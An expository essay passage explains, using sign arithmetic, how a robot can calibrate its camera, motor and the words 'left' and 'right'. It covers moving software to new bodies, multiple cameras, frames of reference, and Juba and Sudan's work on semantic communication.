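Suppose a ball is on side x. The robot's code for it is s × x, and the word with that code is w × s × x, so the robot's reports are correct if w × s = +1. If someone says "turn left", the code is w and the robot turns towards side w × m, so its turns are correct if w × m = +1.

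The robot can discover part of this alone. It starts with a ball straight ahead and sends +1 to the motor. It turns towards side m, which leaves the ball on the opposite side, −m, so the camera now gives the code −s × m. If that code is −1, then s × m = +1. (A test in *Lost in Space?* (2026) gives vision-language models a related task. They see two pictures and have to say whether the camera turned left or right between them. It is an easy question to get backwards, because the scene moves to the right in the picture when the camera turns left.)

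If s × m = +1, the robot can turn towards a ball by sending the ball's code to the motor unchanged. If s × m = −1, it has to reverse the code first. Either way, it can learn to follow a ball around a room without being told which side is called left, just as a small child can put his shoes on the correct feet without knowing which one is called left.

The words need outside help. These are the four possible cases when s = +1:

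| s | w | m | s × m | Reports | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | Correct | Correct |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | Wrong | Wrong |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | Correct | Wrong |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | Wrong | Correct |

One outside check settles both columns. Someone puts a ball on the robot's left and asks where it is. The robot's answer gives w × s, and multiplying that by s × m gives w × m, because s × s = 1. An engineer who checked only the reports, and never let the robot move and watch, would miss the mistake in the third row.

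The other four cases, with s = −1, reverse all three signs. The robot's behaviour depends only on products of two signs, which stay the same, so nothing it says or does will change. Its code for left could be +1 or −1 and no test of its behaviour would reveal which, much as two people might agree about left even if their experiences of it were reversed. When Cui and colleagues renumbered the columns, they in effect reversed s but not w, which is why the answers changed.

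### Moving to a different body

Engineers can use the same arithmetic to work out what they must supply when they put a robot's software into a new body. Suppose they have already checked the words in the old body and then change only the motor. The robot moves, watches, and finds the new value of s × m. Since w × s is still +1, it can work out w × m without another lesson. If they change only the camera, w × m keeps its old value, and the robot can combine it with the new s × m to find w × s.

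If they replace the camera and motor at once, the robot can still find s × m, but the two old results that involve w no longer apply, so it needs one new outside check. If the new camera mirrors the picture and the new motor's wires are crossed, for example, the robot will follow balls perfectly but report every ball on the wrong side and turn the wrong way when asked.

A camera mounted upside down is easier to correct for than a mirrored picture, because it reverses up and down as well as left and right. Dropped objects seem to fall upwards, which they don't in a mirrored picture, so the robot can notice the error and turn the picture back.

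Engineers often supply the connection as a set of calibrated axes. *Geometrically-Constrained Agent for Spatial Reasoning* (2025) points one camera axis forward and another down, then uses the right-hand rule to set the third. For an object, *LeRF* (2026) uses front, left and up as the axes and specifies a right-handed system with the formula front × left = up. (The × is a way of multiplying two arrows to get a third at right angles to both.) As with the coordinates the speaker sent to the learner, the formula fixes the order of the numbers but doesn't show which side of the room they refer to. A person who already knows left from right has to install the camera and check that its picture is the correct way round.

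People can also supply demonstrations. If a person drives the new robot to the left while the computer records the command "turn left", the recording links the word to the motor, and also to the camera if it includes the camera's pictures. But a recording made with one robot may not work for another. If the same signal makes their motors turn opposite ways, copying the signals will make the second robot turn right when it should turn left. Copying the direction in which the picture moves will work as long as both cameras deliver their pictures the same way round.

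A model trained on captioned pictures has already learned to link "left" with one side of the picture, so engineers can sometimes connect it to a body without teaching it left and right separately. *GPT-6-Astra Lights Up Embodied Navigation* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could use phrases such as "left of" a landmark to choose its way through buildings, with no training for that task. The scores are for whole routes, so they don't measure how often the model got an individual left or right correct.

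### Several cameras, or no front

A robot with a second camera facing backwards must also learn that things on its left appear on the right-hand side of the rear picture. The robot can't learn this from turning alone, because when it turns left, the scene moves to the right in both pictures. It first has to find out that the second camera faces backwards, which it can do by driving forwards and seeing things shrink in the rear picture. Then it can work out that during the left turn, a ball behind it moved towards the robot's left, while a ball in front moved towards the robot's right.

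A robot with n cameras and p motors has n + p signs to settle, plus one for the words "left" and "right". By moving and watching, it can work out how the signs of all its cameras and motors relate, as long as each motor changes what some camera sees and the cameras' views can be linked through such movements. It then needs only one outside check to attach the words. Reversing all n + p + 1 signs together would not change what the robot does.

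Some machines have no front. A round robot with cameras on every side may be able to drive in any direction without turning. Its left is undefined until someone chooses a front, such as the side with the charging socket or the side it is moving towards. But it can obey "turn left" without a front, because a left turn is anticlockwise as seen from above, which requires only up and down. For a drifting spherical probe with no top, "turn left" would make no sense until someone chose a top.

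The object in an instruction may also lack a front. *AlloEgo-VLM* (2026) gives the example of a robot asked to find the sofa to the right of a table. The paper's comparison systems use the camera's right, whereas AlloEgo-VLM may give the table an imaginary front and use the table's right. The two readings can pick out different sofas even if every camera and motor is connected correctly, so the person giving the instruction may have to say which reading they mean.

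### When success can replace a sample

Perhaps the robot could learn what "left" means by trying to do what people ask. Juba and Sudan (2007), in *Towards Universal Semantic Communication*, consider a more general problem, in which an extraterrestrial, Alice, and a human, Bob, share no language. They point out that if the two had a dictionary in which "left" and "right" were swapped, along with other such pairs, their conversation could still make perfect sense to both. Juba and Sudan therefore count a conversation as a success if neither party can tell it apart from one, and ask what Bob wants from the conversation.

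In Juba and Sudan's main example, Bob wants the answer to a yes-or-no question that is too hard for him to compute, such as whether his computer has a virus. He tries possible interpretations of Alice's messages one after another and rejects any whose answers fail his checks. Juba and Sudan prove that if Alice is powerful and helpful enough, this can work for a large class of problems called PSPACE, roughly those a computer can solve with limited memory, however long it takes. For problems outside this class, any method Bob uses will fail with some Alice who could have helped somebody else.

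The search may take a very long time, because the number of interpretations can double with every yes-or-no choice left open. Left and right add only one such choice, so a robot that already interprets everything else correctly has just two interpretations to try. Suppose it faces two doors and someone tells it, "The charger is behind the door on your left." It opens the door on the side it has labelled "left". If the charger is there, it keeps its labels, and if not, it swaps them.

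This works only if the result depends on the label and the robot can recognise success. If there were a charger behind each door, the robot would succeed either way and learn nothing. The labels must also keep the same meaning from one attempt to the next. Juba and Sudan describe an Alice who secretly reverses her answers at random. Bob can't use her answers, although someone who knew when she had reversed them could. The same problem arises when a program flips pictures at random without changing their captions.

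A failure could also mean that the robot used the wrong frame of reference. If the instruction had said only "the door on the left", the speaker might have been facing the other way. The robot would then have to try again with the speaker facing the same way as itself, so that only swapped labels would lead it to the wrong door.

Feedback from a person can replace the search for the charger, but the person has to see which way the robot turned before saying "wrong". The turn is then a shared sample, as a tap on the hand would be. Nobody needs to watch the robot search for the charger, because the speaker and the robot share the same corridor. In a mirror image of that corridor, the same sentence and search would lead the robot to attach "left" to the opposite side.
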